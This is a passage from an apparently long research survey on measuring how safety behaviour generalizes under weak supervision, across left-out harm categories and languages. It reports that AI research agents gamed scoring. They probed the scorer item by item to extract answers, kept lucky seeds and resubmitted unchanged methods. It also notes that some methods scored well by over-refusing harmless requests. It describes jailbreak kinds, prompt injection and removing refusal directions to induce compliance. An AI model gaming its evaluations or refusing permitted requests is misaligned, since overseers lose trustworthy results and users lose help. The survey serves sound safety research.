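The harmless requests in step 3 expose a student that simply refuses anything unfamiliar.

The experimenter must also decide whether to remove the category from the supervisor's training data. A supervisor that trained on self-harm requests but labels none of them may do well on the test because of knowledge that its labels could not transfer, which lowers PGR. Removing the category from the supervisor's data too makes it a better stand-in for human raters who have never encountered that harm.

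### Should the ceiling model see the category?

The ceiling model can train on correct labels for the same reduced data as the student, or for the full data, including the removed category. This choice can change PGR enormously. Suppose that on the removed category the supervisor refuses 40% of harmful requests and the student 55%. A ceiling model trained without the category refuses 60%, and one trained with it refuses 90%. Then

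$$\text{PGR}_{\text{without}} = \frac{55-40}{60-40} = 75\% \qquad \text{PGR}_{\text{with}} = \frac{55-40}{90-40} = 30\%$$

The 75% measures the effect of weak labels alone, because the student and this ceiling model differ only in who labelled their data. The 30% measures how close the student comes to a model whose developers had anticipated the harm. The student is 35 points short of that model, 5 because of weak labels and 30 because of the missing category, so better labels on the remaining categories would probably not help much.

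The ceiling model trained without the category is closer to the original definition of PGR, but it can fail on that category just as the student can. If it refused only 42% of the requests, the same student would have a PGR of 750%. A developer who wants to know how safe the student is on new harms learns more from a comparison with the ceiling model trained with the category. Reporting PGR against both ceilings requires only one extra training run, because a single model trained on every category can serve as the second ceiling whichever category is left out.

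### Keeping the category out

Many requests belong to more than one category. A phishing email aimed at pensioners is both fraud and a cyberattack, so removing everything labelled "fraud" may leave many fraud examples in the training data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which reports that harm types share this mechanism, describes a way to separate overlapping categories. The researchers used examples from one category to choose which parts of a model to prune, then tested the effect on another. They had a judge model assign each request in AdvBench to every category that fitted, and kept those that belonged to the training category but not the test category. They then checked by hand that none from the test category remained, and removed any test requests that belonged to the training category. They ran the experiment only if at least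 50 training examples were left, which can rule out small categories.

It's harder to remove what a model learned earlier. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026) tests a form of steering, which makes a model safer by shifting its internal activations in chosen directions. The researchers derived the directions from seven harm categories and tested them on 1,400 requests from seven others. The share of requests that Qwen3-8B handled safely rose from 94.07% to 95.57%, a difference of 21 requests. The model had probably learned about the tested categories before, since it handled 94% of the requests safely without steering. A leave-one-category-out test would be similarly uninformative if the strong student had already had safety training. Experimenters can start from a base model instead, though its pretraining text will still have discussed most kinds of harm.

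### What correct labels achieve on a missing category

In several experiments, researchers removed topics or datasets from the training data of safety classifiers. All the labels were correct, so the results suggest how a ceiling model trained without a given category might perform, but they can't show what a weakly supervised student would do.

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small classifier to flag unsafe prompts. They trained one version on all topics in WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, and another with four randomly chosen topics removed all at once rather than in rotation. They compared the two versions by F1, which combines the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

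| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without the four |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The choice of which of the two classifiers to use as the ceiling model would hardly matter on three of the topics, but it would matter a great deal on copyright, where the drop may be worse than it looks. WildGuardMix assigns topics only to unsafe prompts, so if each score covers only the prompts in that topic, false alarms are impossible. The fall from 87.3 to 62.2 would then mean the classifier caught about 45% of the copyright prompts instead of 77%.

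Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the classifier learned general signs of unsafe behaviour rather than words specific to each topic. This may be partly right, but some of the removed topics were closely related to topics still in the data. For example, WildGuardMix has a separate topic for causing material harm through misinformation, which remained when disinformation was removed. A request to reproduce a whole novel has no such closely related topic. This fits Lang and colleagues' theory, which gives guarantees on new inputs only if they have neighbours among the labelled ones. The result of a leave-one-category-out test therefore also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides harm. Removing every topic related to misinformation would be a harder test than removing one of two.

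Leaving related datasets out of training together made a large difference in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026). Fomin trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. The main score was AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin left out each dataset in turn. Fomin then left out whole groups of datasets, which were based on broad types of input rather than harm categories such as fraud. The figures for these group tests are the share of prompts classified correctly.

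| Type of input | One dataset left out | Whole group left out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The direct harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts produce similar activations. When Fomin left out only one, the classifier could still learn from the other, but accuracy fell by 26.5 points when both were left out. The cutoff may explain part of that fall. Fomin's classifiers flagged prompts that scored above 0.5, but the best cutoff across all the left-out datasets was 0.01. A lower cutoff might catch more harmful requests, though it would also cause more false alarms, and a developer can't tune it for a kind of request that nobody has seen yet.

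The classifiers probably learned, in part, to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognizing one of these datasets was enough to label its prompts correctly. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, but none changed accuracy on left-out datasets by more than two points. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), similar classifiers scored about 99% on familiar data but caught between 0% and 42% of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench.

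Weak supervision wouldn't remove this problem. If the supervisor has learned to recognize datasets, as Ye and colleagues' supervisor may have learned to recognize ChatGPT's prompts, its errors will be systematic and the student will tend to learn them. A ceiling model trained on the same datasets could also learn the shortcut, even from correct labels. A high PGR on a new dataset might then mean only that the student and the ceiling model fail in the same way.

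### GENIES and the generalization of oversight

Reward models can also learn a standard other than the intended one. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this early on in *Generalization Analogies*. They shared the concern that motivates weak-to-strong research, but the remedy they considered was to train only on examples that people can judge reliably and hope that the model applies the same standard to those they can't. To see when this works, they built 69 distribution shifts, each with a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing. The labels were correct, so any failure came from the shift.

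Many results looked excellent. After training on answers to Python programming problems, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to 84% of US history questions, where guessing would give 50%. After training on easy visual pattern puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones.

Clymer and colleagues then built shifts that separate following instructions from things that usually accompany it, and the reward models often failed on them. When a prompt offered \$100 for disobeying an instruction, they often scored the disobedient answer higher. When an instruction explicitly asked for a wrong answer, they scored the accurate one higher. On the target datasets, LLaMA-30B was right 66% of the time on average, but it agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that always chose the answer to which the pretrained model assigned the higher probability. Larger models did better on the ordinary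 shifts but, on average, no better on those designed to reveal whether a model had learned something other than the intended behaviour. This is a problem for weak-to-strong generalization, which relies on a capable student selecting the intended concept from all those it learned in pretraining.

The 15 most difficult shifts make up the GENIES benchmark. Its score is

$$\text{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

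where $S$ is the accuracy of the model trained on the source, $Z$ is the accuracy of the crude rule, and $T$ is the accuracy of the same model trained on up to 650 examples of the target task. $T$ therefore comes from a ceiling model that has seen the missing category. A method that reached this ceiling on every shift would average 48%. The best method, which looks for a direction in the model's activations that separates good answers from bad ones, averaged 12%, and standard fine-tuning averaged 4%. Dividing by 48% gives roughly 25% and 8%. These ratios have the same form as PGR, $(S-Z)/(T-Z)$, with the crude rule in place of the supervisor. Even the best method was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts.

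Training and testing on the same target data would have favoured the wrong method. When Clymer and colleagues did this, fine-tuning was 94% accurate and the best GENIES method was 86% accurate.

They also describe how a ceiling model trained on the target category can set too high a standard. The training may teach it new facts or skills, or a quirk of the target data. In some of their datasets, for example, the wording of the prompt gave away the correct answer, so they made cleaned versions for training the ceiling model. Similarly, if the requests in a harm category all follow one template, the ceiling model might learn the template, and the student would look worse for not having learned it.

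### Weak supervision tested on other benchmarks

The experiment by Wen and colleagues did use weak labels, and its test included benchmarks left out of training. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base on choosing the better of two chat answers. The training data came from the preference datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test combined new items from these with items from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The PGRs of 0.23 for the best human-tuned method and 0.97 for the AI agents' best method come from this mixed test.

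Each figure covers the whole test, so it is hard to tell how much either student recovered on the unfamiliar benchmarks. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling was the same size in both halves of the test, a PGR of 0.23 could mean 0.23 on both, or 0.46 on familiar data and zero on unfamiliar data. A PGR of 0.97 allows for less difference between the halves.

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, where the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but, according to Anthropic, made results worse on coding. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate for code. The researchers trained a new student on weak labels for each task, so they tested whether the method transfers,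 rather than whether a trained student does, as a leave-one-category-out test would. A method could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other.

On held-out chat preferences, Claude Sonnet 4 gained a statistically insignificant 0.5 points. Anthropic's announcement describes the method used as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, so the trial provides no evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The method tested estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preference between the answers, and updates the estimates as the student improves. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too faint to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences badly, since they only had the model choose between "A" and "B" without reasoning first.

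The agents also found several ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it.
- On coding, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which of these groups tended to be correct. They also wrote tests and ran the code, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary.
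- Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system. They changed the prediction for one test item, left the rest alone and checked whether PGR went up.

The last trick works because a single answer measurably changes PGR. With 1,000 test items and a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, one more correct answer raises PGR by half a percentage point.

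Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But testing on unfamiliar data wouldn't have been enough to catch them, because a left-out benchmark can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on it. On mathematics and coding, the methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the out-of-distribution test, which used harder problems but presumably contained the same patterns.

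None of these tasks required the student to decide whether to fulfil a harmful request.

### Jailbreaks and nine other failures

A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), did measure safety behaviour. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The study shows how to test a safety method, but it provides no evidence about what weak supervision can achieve because it uses no weak labels or weak supervisor.

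For jailbreaks, the agents worked on Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. They could see its overall scores against three kinds of attack, but not the test items. One attack adds a string of characters to the harmful request, another has the model play a role, and the third rewords the request. For each attack, Chen and colleagues measured headroom closed, which is how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closes. They then took the geometric mean over the three attacks. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 37% would average 67%, rather than the 72% an ordinary mean would give, and a method that failed to improve on one attack would score zero. The best of 152 methods averaged 67%.

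The researchers then tested on StrongREJECT, a benchmark the agents had never seen, with an unfamiliar family of jailbreaks and a different way of grading answers. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on it, and the top methods for the other nine failures did the same on their own held-out benchmarks. A leading method also worked on Olmo-3-7B, a model 1.8 times as large. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numbers, so it isn't clear how much of the 67% carried over. In another test, an AI auditor invented new scenarios and talked to the models for up to five turns. The trained models behaved more safely than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

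This test is much broader than those used in most of the weak-to-strong experiments, but Chen and colleagues chose the held-out benchmarks to probe the same mechanism as the training benchmarks. StrongREJECT therefore tests new jailbreaks, not a new kind of failure. The design also doesn't ensure that StrongREJECT's harm categories were missing from the training data, so its results can't replace a leave-one-category-out test.

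Chen and colleagues also checked whether scoring against several benchmarks had been necessary. They gave three new teams of agents the same model but only one jailbreak benchmark each. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the headroom in the HarmBench team, 24% in the JailbreakBench team and 79% in the StrongREJECT team. But when the researchers tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks it hadn't been scored on, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

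Methods could easily score well by refusing more requests. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed a check because they refused too many harmless requests closed 95% of the headroom, compared with 43% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%. A PGR computed from safe-response rates alone would have ranked the failing methods first.

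A similar experiment tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A method developed on one benchmark closed 71% of the headroom there, but −12%, 2% and 69% on three held-out benchmarks. A researcher who had held out only one of the three could have reported almost perfect transfer or none, depending on which one they chose.

### Repeated scoring on one test set

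A test set stops being independent when researchers use its scores to choose between methods, even if no model trains on it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each gets about half of a 200-item test right. The standard error is about 3.5 points, and if the errors are independent, the highest score will be about nine points too high on average. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, this raises PGR by almost 0.5 without any improvement in the student. The bias would be smaller if the methods made similar errors.

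Chen and colleagues tried roughly 150 methods for most failures, on benchmarks that averaged about 200 items. They note that this biases their best scores upwards. Some agents exploited the noise in the scores by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating.

High scores also seemed to bring diminishing returns on independent tests. The AI auditor rated deception on a ten-point scale where lower is safer. It gave the untrained model 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The researchers treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of two failures. The cause could be noise in the ranking or a limit to how safe such small models can become.

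The held-out benchmarks were not entirely independent either, because Chen and colleagues used them to choose which of the leading methods to try on the larger model and in the audit. They then scored the larger model on the same benchmarks. They treat the audit as the final test because they did not use it to select anything.

Leave-one-category-out tests are especially prone to this problem. If a researcher adjusts the method after seeing the results and reruns the tests, every category has influenced the method, even though each student is still tested on a category it never trained on. It would be safer to set aside a few harm categories at the start, choose a method using leave-one-out tests on the rest, and score the final method once on the reserved categories. The reserved requests should also come from a different source, since a student might otherwise succeed by recognizing the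 dataset.

Limiting the number of submissions is less effective. Wen and colleagues found that it suppressed their agents' tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks.

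## Safety behaviour trained on English labels and tested in other languages

A new language is in one respect a milder change than a missing harm category. A request for a phishing email means the same in English and in Yoruba, so a model that can already identify fraud only has to identify it in other words. The change is also very common, because most safety data are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English.

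A translation shares few words with the original, so it can be a neighbour in Lang and colleagues' sense only if the model represents the two sentences similarly. Large models often do, at least for languages that were common in their pretraining text.

### Evidence that English training carries over

Some of the best results concern toxic language. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They gave the models about 1,000 provocative prompts in each of 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations per prompt. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The drop was smaller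 for the larger models, probably because the researchers trained less than 2% of those models' parameters.

Li and colleagues also looked for the cause and found 36 neurons in mGPT, out of almost 200,000, that promoted toxic words in several languages. Suppressing these neurons, without any training, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English training had made the same neurons less active in every language. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages where mGPT's representation of a sentence was more useful for identifying its English translation (a correlation of 0.73). It fell least in languages such as Hindi and Korean.

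Reward models transfer well too. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained three-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen reward models on 86,000 English preferences, and others on machine translations of the same data into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. On the safety items of a translated benchmark, the English-trained models were right 83% to 89% of the time. In all eight comparisons, they beat the models trained in the tested language, by 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points. Part of this advantage may come from translation errors, which affected only the other models' training data. None of the four languages is low-resource, meaning that models have little training text in it.

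*Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) had found similar transfer for summarization and dialogue. For helpfulness, the results favour training on a mixture of languages. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on preferences for 50,000 prompts. On languages outside the training data, its answers beat those of the same model without preference training 46.3% of the time after English-only training, and up to 54.9% when the prompts covered five languages. Because the judge could declare ties, a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement, and Dang and colleagues describe the 46.3% as one.

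None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which refusals transferred poorly. A model can produce less toxic text by avoiding certain words and ideas, but it has to recognize what the user wants in order to refuse a request.

### Harmful requests in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested refusals directly. They used Google Translate to put 572 harmful English prompts into 13 other languages and gave them to three chat models. These are some of the compliance rates:

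| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

The paper's text gives Qwen's Yoruba figure as 74.9%. The differences between European languages are often small enough to be noise, but those for Korean and Yoruba are too large for that. The amount of training text doesn't fully explain the ranking, since Llama complied almost three times as often in Korean as in Thai, even though Wang and colleagues count Thai among the less well-resourced languages.

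These are finished products, and their developers may have trained them on safety data in several languages. The results therefore show how uneven refusals are, but not what training on English labels alone can achieve.

### English-only refusal training

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the more controlled test. They took 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had disabled, and retrained them with DPO on pairs of answers to harmful requests, in which the preferred answer was always a refusal. The test had 1,400 requests in each of 12 European languages, with 100 in each of 14 harm categories. The low-resource group was Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table gives average attack success rates.

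| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

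Training the 70B model on English alone closed 87% of the headroom in the low-resource languages, compared with 99% for training on all twelve languages. But the average of 9.06% includes 13.5% for Slovak and 19.8% for Slovenian. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone is not enough, even for harm categories that the English data cover.

The model trained on all twelve languages had twelve times as many training pairs as the English-only model, which might explain some of its advantage. Quantity can't easily explain all of it, because training on the six high-resource languages used six times as many pairs and still left a rate of 5.18%.

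In the 8B results, by contrast, English-only training beat training on all twelve languages in the low-resource group. English training even worked better than Latvian training on Latvian requests. A model trained only on Latvian pairs complied with 8.1% of Latvian requests and 35% of English ones, while the English-trained model complied with 6.2% and 0.9%. However, after English-only training, the share of the 8B model's answers that were in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If the model switched to English before refusing, it may have been using its English safety behaviour rather than refusing in Slovenian.

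The starting point also matters because both models had learned to refuse in many languages before developers disabled this behaviour. Training on a few thousand English pairs may therefore have repaired an existing mechanism, whereas a student trained from a base model would have to learn one.

The languages in this experiment are also much better documented than Yoruba. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, reports that several studies identify thin pretraining coverage as the main obstacle to transfer. Safety training mostly helps in languages the model has already learned. One study in the review found that training a model on a new language, even with harmless data, could weaken its existing safety behaviour.

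### Is the refusal mechanism shared?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model refuses a request in one language and complies with the same request in another. One is that the model has a single internal signal for refusing, but requests in some languages don't trigger it strongly enough.

Wang and colleagues looked for this signal by averaging a model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones. The difference between the averages is the *refusal direction*:

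$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

With $\hat{r}$ as the same direction scaled to length one, an experimenter can remove it from an activation $x$, or add it with strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x \qquad\qquad x' = x + \alpha\hat{r}$$

Removing the English direction made the models comply far more often in every language. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more. Adding the English direction reduced compliance. In Gemma, it fell to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. These results are good evidence that refusals in different languages depend on something the languages share.

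The evidence on why the signal stays weak is less convincing. Wang and colleagues report that harmful and harmless prompts form clearly separate clusters in English but overlap more in other languages. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are compact and far apart. For Llama, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. Yet Llama complied with only 3.5% of the German prompts and 82.9% of the Yoruba ones, so the score doesn't predict which languages fail. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so some of the separation may reflect style or topic, which Fomin's classifiers also relied on.

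### Shared neurons and pathways

A related explanation attributes refusals to a small set of components that a model uses in several languages. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, identified neurons that contribute to refusing harmful requests but matter little for ordinary ones. They then linked pairs of neurons in adjacent layers if the two were active together or if changing one affected the other. They call the links that appear in both English and another language *shared safety pathways*.

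To test these pathways, the researchers replaced the pathways' activations with their average values on harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the average attack success rate on translated AdvBench requests from 32.5% to 91.7%, while replacing the activations of an equal number of random pathways left the rate at 32.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 31.4% to 52.7%. Before the replacement, responses were also safer in languages with more shared pathways.

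One result fits this explanation poorly. Disabling all of a language's safety pathways in Qwen raised the rate to only 82.7%, less than disabling just the shared pathways did, although these are a subset. If every pathway added to the tendency to refuse, disabling more of them should raise the rate at least as much.

In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons separately in six languages, rather than using English as the reference, and kept those near the top in all six. These made up 0.12% of the neurons they examined in Qwen3-8B. Switching them off raised average attack success from 16.4% to 69.1%, while switching off random neurons raised it to 17.6%. They also recorded the shared neurons' activity during English and Chinese refusals, and adding that activity while the models answered in other languages reduced attack success.

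Miao and colleagues updated only the parameters in the safety pathways of Gemma-2-9B, leaving one language out of the training data in each run. Average attack success in the left-out languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. This is good evidence of transfer to a new language, but the training data included several languages besides English.

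These findings are compatible with a shared refusal direction, since the neurons could produce it. Under both explanations, the model has a working refusal mechanism that requests in some languages fail to trigger.

### Does the model recognize the harm at all?

A more pessimistic possibility is that the model doesn't represent harm in some languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and wrote a second version of each to suit local ways of speaking. The researchers then calculated how much of the English refusal direction reappears in language $\ell$:

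$$\text{retained}_\ell = \frac{r_{\text{English}}^\top\, r_\ell}{r_{\text{English}}^\top\, r_{\text{English}}} \times 100\%$$

With the literal translations, the figure was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Even 27% may not help much in practice, because Llama-3.1-8B complied with 49% of the Swahili AdvBench requests in Miao and colleagues' tests.

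A low figure means that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts does not resemble the difference in English. The model could still represent harm in some other way, and Oppong and colleagues argue that it does but fails to connect that representation to refusal. In one example, Mistral understood a harmful request in Swahili and fulfilled it in fluent Swahili. They also cite the nearly identical directions produced by the literal and localized prompts, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two versions of each prompt have the same meaning and the researchers subtracted the same harmless average from both. The directions could therefore match even if the model did not recognize the requests as harmful.

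A better test would be to train a classifier on activations from Twi prompts, with harmful and harmless requests matched for topic and style. If the classifier could not separate them, the case for missing representations would be much stronger. The experiments by Oppong and colleagues are also correlational, unlike those that switched neurons off or changed activations.

Safety behaviour may fail to transfer for different reasons in different languages. A model that writes good Korean but complies with a quarter of harmful Korean requests probably has safety behaviour that Korean requests don't reliably trigger. A model that can barely read Twi has a more basic comprehension problem, which safety training can't do much to fix.

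The student and the ceiling model start from the same pretrained model, so if that model handles Twi poorly, neither will refuse reliably in Twi. Weak labels can make the student worse than the ceiling model if they train it to rely on a cue that exists only in English. The keyword student described earlier would fail in every other language, even one that the pretrained model handles well.

### Computing PGR for each language

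The formula for PGR stays the same, but all three safe-response rates must come from the same language. The experiment would go as follows.

1. Train the supervisor, student and ceiling model in the usual way, but on English requests only.
2. Translate one set of test requests into every language, and have native speakers check the translations.
3. Give all three models the same requests and score their answers with the same judge.
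4. Report the three rates along with PGR, with English as the baseline.

Suppose the results are these:

| Test language | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 85% | 90% | 75% |
| Korean | 50% | 62% | 74% | 50% |

Every model does worse in Korean than in English, but the gap between the student and the ceiling model also grows, from 5 points to 12. The weak labels have therefore reduced safety more in Korean than in English. If PGR had stayed at 75%, the student would have scored 68% in Korean.

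Real results may be less tidy. The English-only runs by Krasnodębska and colleagues include a small and a large model trained on correct English labels, which could serve as a supervisor and a ceiling model. In all six low-resource languages the small model was safer, though only barely in Polish. In Slovenian it had a safe-response rate of 97.9%, against 80.2% for the large one. A student that scored 85% would have a PGR of

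$$\frac{85 - 97.9}{80.2 - 97.9} = \frac{-12.9}{-17.7} \approx 73\%$$

although it was much less safe than its supervisor. PGR has no useful meaning when the ceiling model itself fails in this way.

As with a left-out harm category, experimenters can add a second ceiling model, this time trained on the tested language. The 70B model trained on all twelve languages had a safe-response rate of 98.5% in Slovenian. If a hypothetical supervisor scored 60% and its student 78%, PGR would be 89% against the English-only ceiling of 80.2% and 47% against the multilingual one. The student would be 20.5 points less safe than the multilingual model, but only 2.2 of those points would come from weak labels. Collecting Slovenian data would therefore help this student far more than improving the English labels.

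### Incoherent answers

Oppong and colleagues had native speakers read the models' answers, which included repeated prompts, unprompted Bible verses in Twi, sudden switches into French or Chinese, and corrupted Amharic script. A safe-response rate counts such answers as successes, as it does the nonsense from Ye and colleagues' GPT-2 models. A judge that only separates refusals from everything else may instead count them as compliance. Wang and colleagues used a classifier for refusal and compliance, so incoherent answers may have inflated their Yoruba figures.

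This can ruin PGR because the supervisor is the smallest model and probably the least fluent. Consider these invented results for Hausa:

| Model | Refuses | Fulfils the request | Incoherent | Safe-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 10% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Student | 50% | 45% | 5% | 55% |
| Ceiling model | 70% | 25% | 5% | 75% |

PGR is (55 − 70)/(75 − 70), or −300%, when calculated from safe-response rates, and (50 − 10)/(70 − 10), or 67%, when calculated from refusals alone. The student has learned to refuse, but it is also more dangerous than its supervisor because it is competent enough to help with harmful requests. Experimenters should therefore report all three kinds of answer and include harmless requests in the same language to check whether the model can hold a conversation in it.

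### Translation errors and unreliable judges

A bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless or meaningless one. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing their prompts with translations back into English, but did not have native speakers correct the prompts. They also translated the models' answers into English before judging them, which could have introduced more errors.

Some judging errors cancel out in PGR. Let $a$ be a model's true attack success rate. If the judge flags a share $t$ of the answers that fulfil a request and a share $f$ of all others, the measured rate is

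$$a' = f + (t - f)\,a$$

When all three models have the same $t$ and $f$, the added $f$ cancels in each difference and the factor $(t-f)$ cancels in the ratio, so PGR doesn't change. Mistranslated requests also cancel if all three models respond to them equally safely. But the measured gap shrinks. With $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, a true gap of 20 points becomes 10, and the same amount of random variation has twice the effect on PGR.

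The judge's errors don't cancel if it treats the models differently, for example by misreading a supervisor's clumsy answers more often than a student's fluent ones. Oppong and colleagues considered AI judges too unreliable for their four languages, so they instead calculated how likely each model was to produce a standard refusal phrase, and found an average probability of about 1%. This method misses refusals that use unexpected words or another language.

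Taking the supervisor's score from one paper and the ceiling model's from another would make PGR meaningless, because papers can report very different attack success rates for the same model and benchmark. For the untreated Llama-3.1-8B on the Bengali part of MultiJail, Miao and colleagues report 49.5% and Xie and colleagues report 65.7%. On Bengali AdvBench requests, they report 40.1% and 72.9%, respectively. Differences in judging, sampling or prompts could explain these gaps.

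Without an English baseline, a filter's general weakness can be mistaken for a failure to transfer to other languages. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a filter that compares each prompt with 13,811 English jailbreaks. On a benchmark of formulaic attacks, its AUC was 0.99 in English and about 0.85 to 0.88 in Russian, Chinese and Arabic. On two more varied benchmarks, its AUC was between 0.59 and 0.70 in every language, and it did no better in English than in the others.

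### A supervisor that doesn't know the language

The supervisor labels only English requests in this design, so its inability to read Hausa doesn't damage the labels, but it does make the weak score hard to interpret. On a yes-or-no safety test in Hausa, the supervisor would get about 50% by guessing. A student that learned Hausa in pretraining might get 75% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 83%. Much of that would reflect the student's knowledge of Hausa rather than what it learned from the weak labels.

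Experimenters can choose a small supervisor with multilingual pretraining, check that it answers harmless questions sensibly in each language, and exclude the languages where it doesn't. They can also report the difference between the student's score and the ceiling model's, which doesn't involve the supervisor's score.

If the supervisor has to label requests in the tested language, its poor knowledge of that language makes the labels less accurate too. Jeon and colleagues studied this labelling shift. Translating the requests into English first might help. Lemofouet and colleagues report that, in one study of toxicity detection, translating and then classifying beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages.

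### The missing experiment

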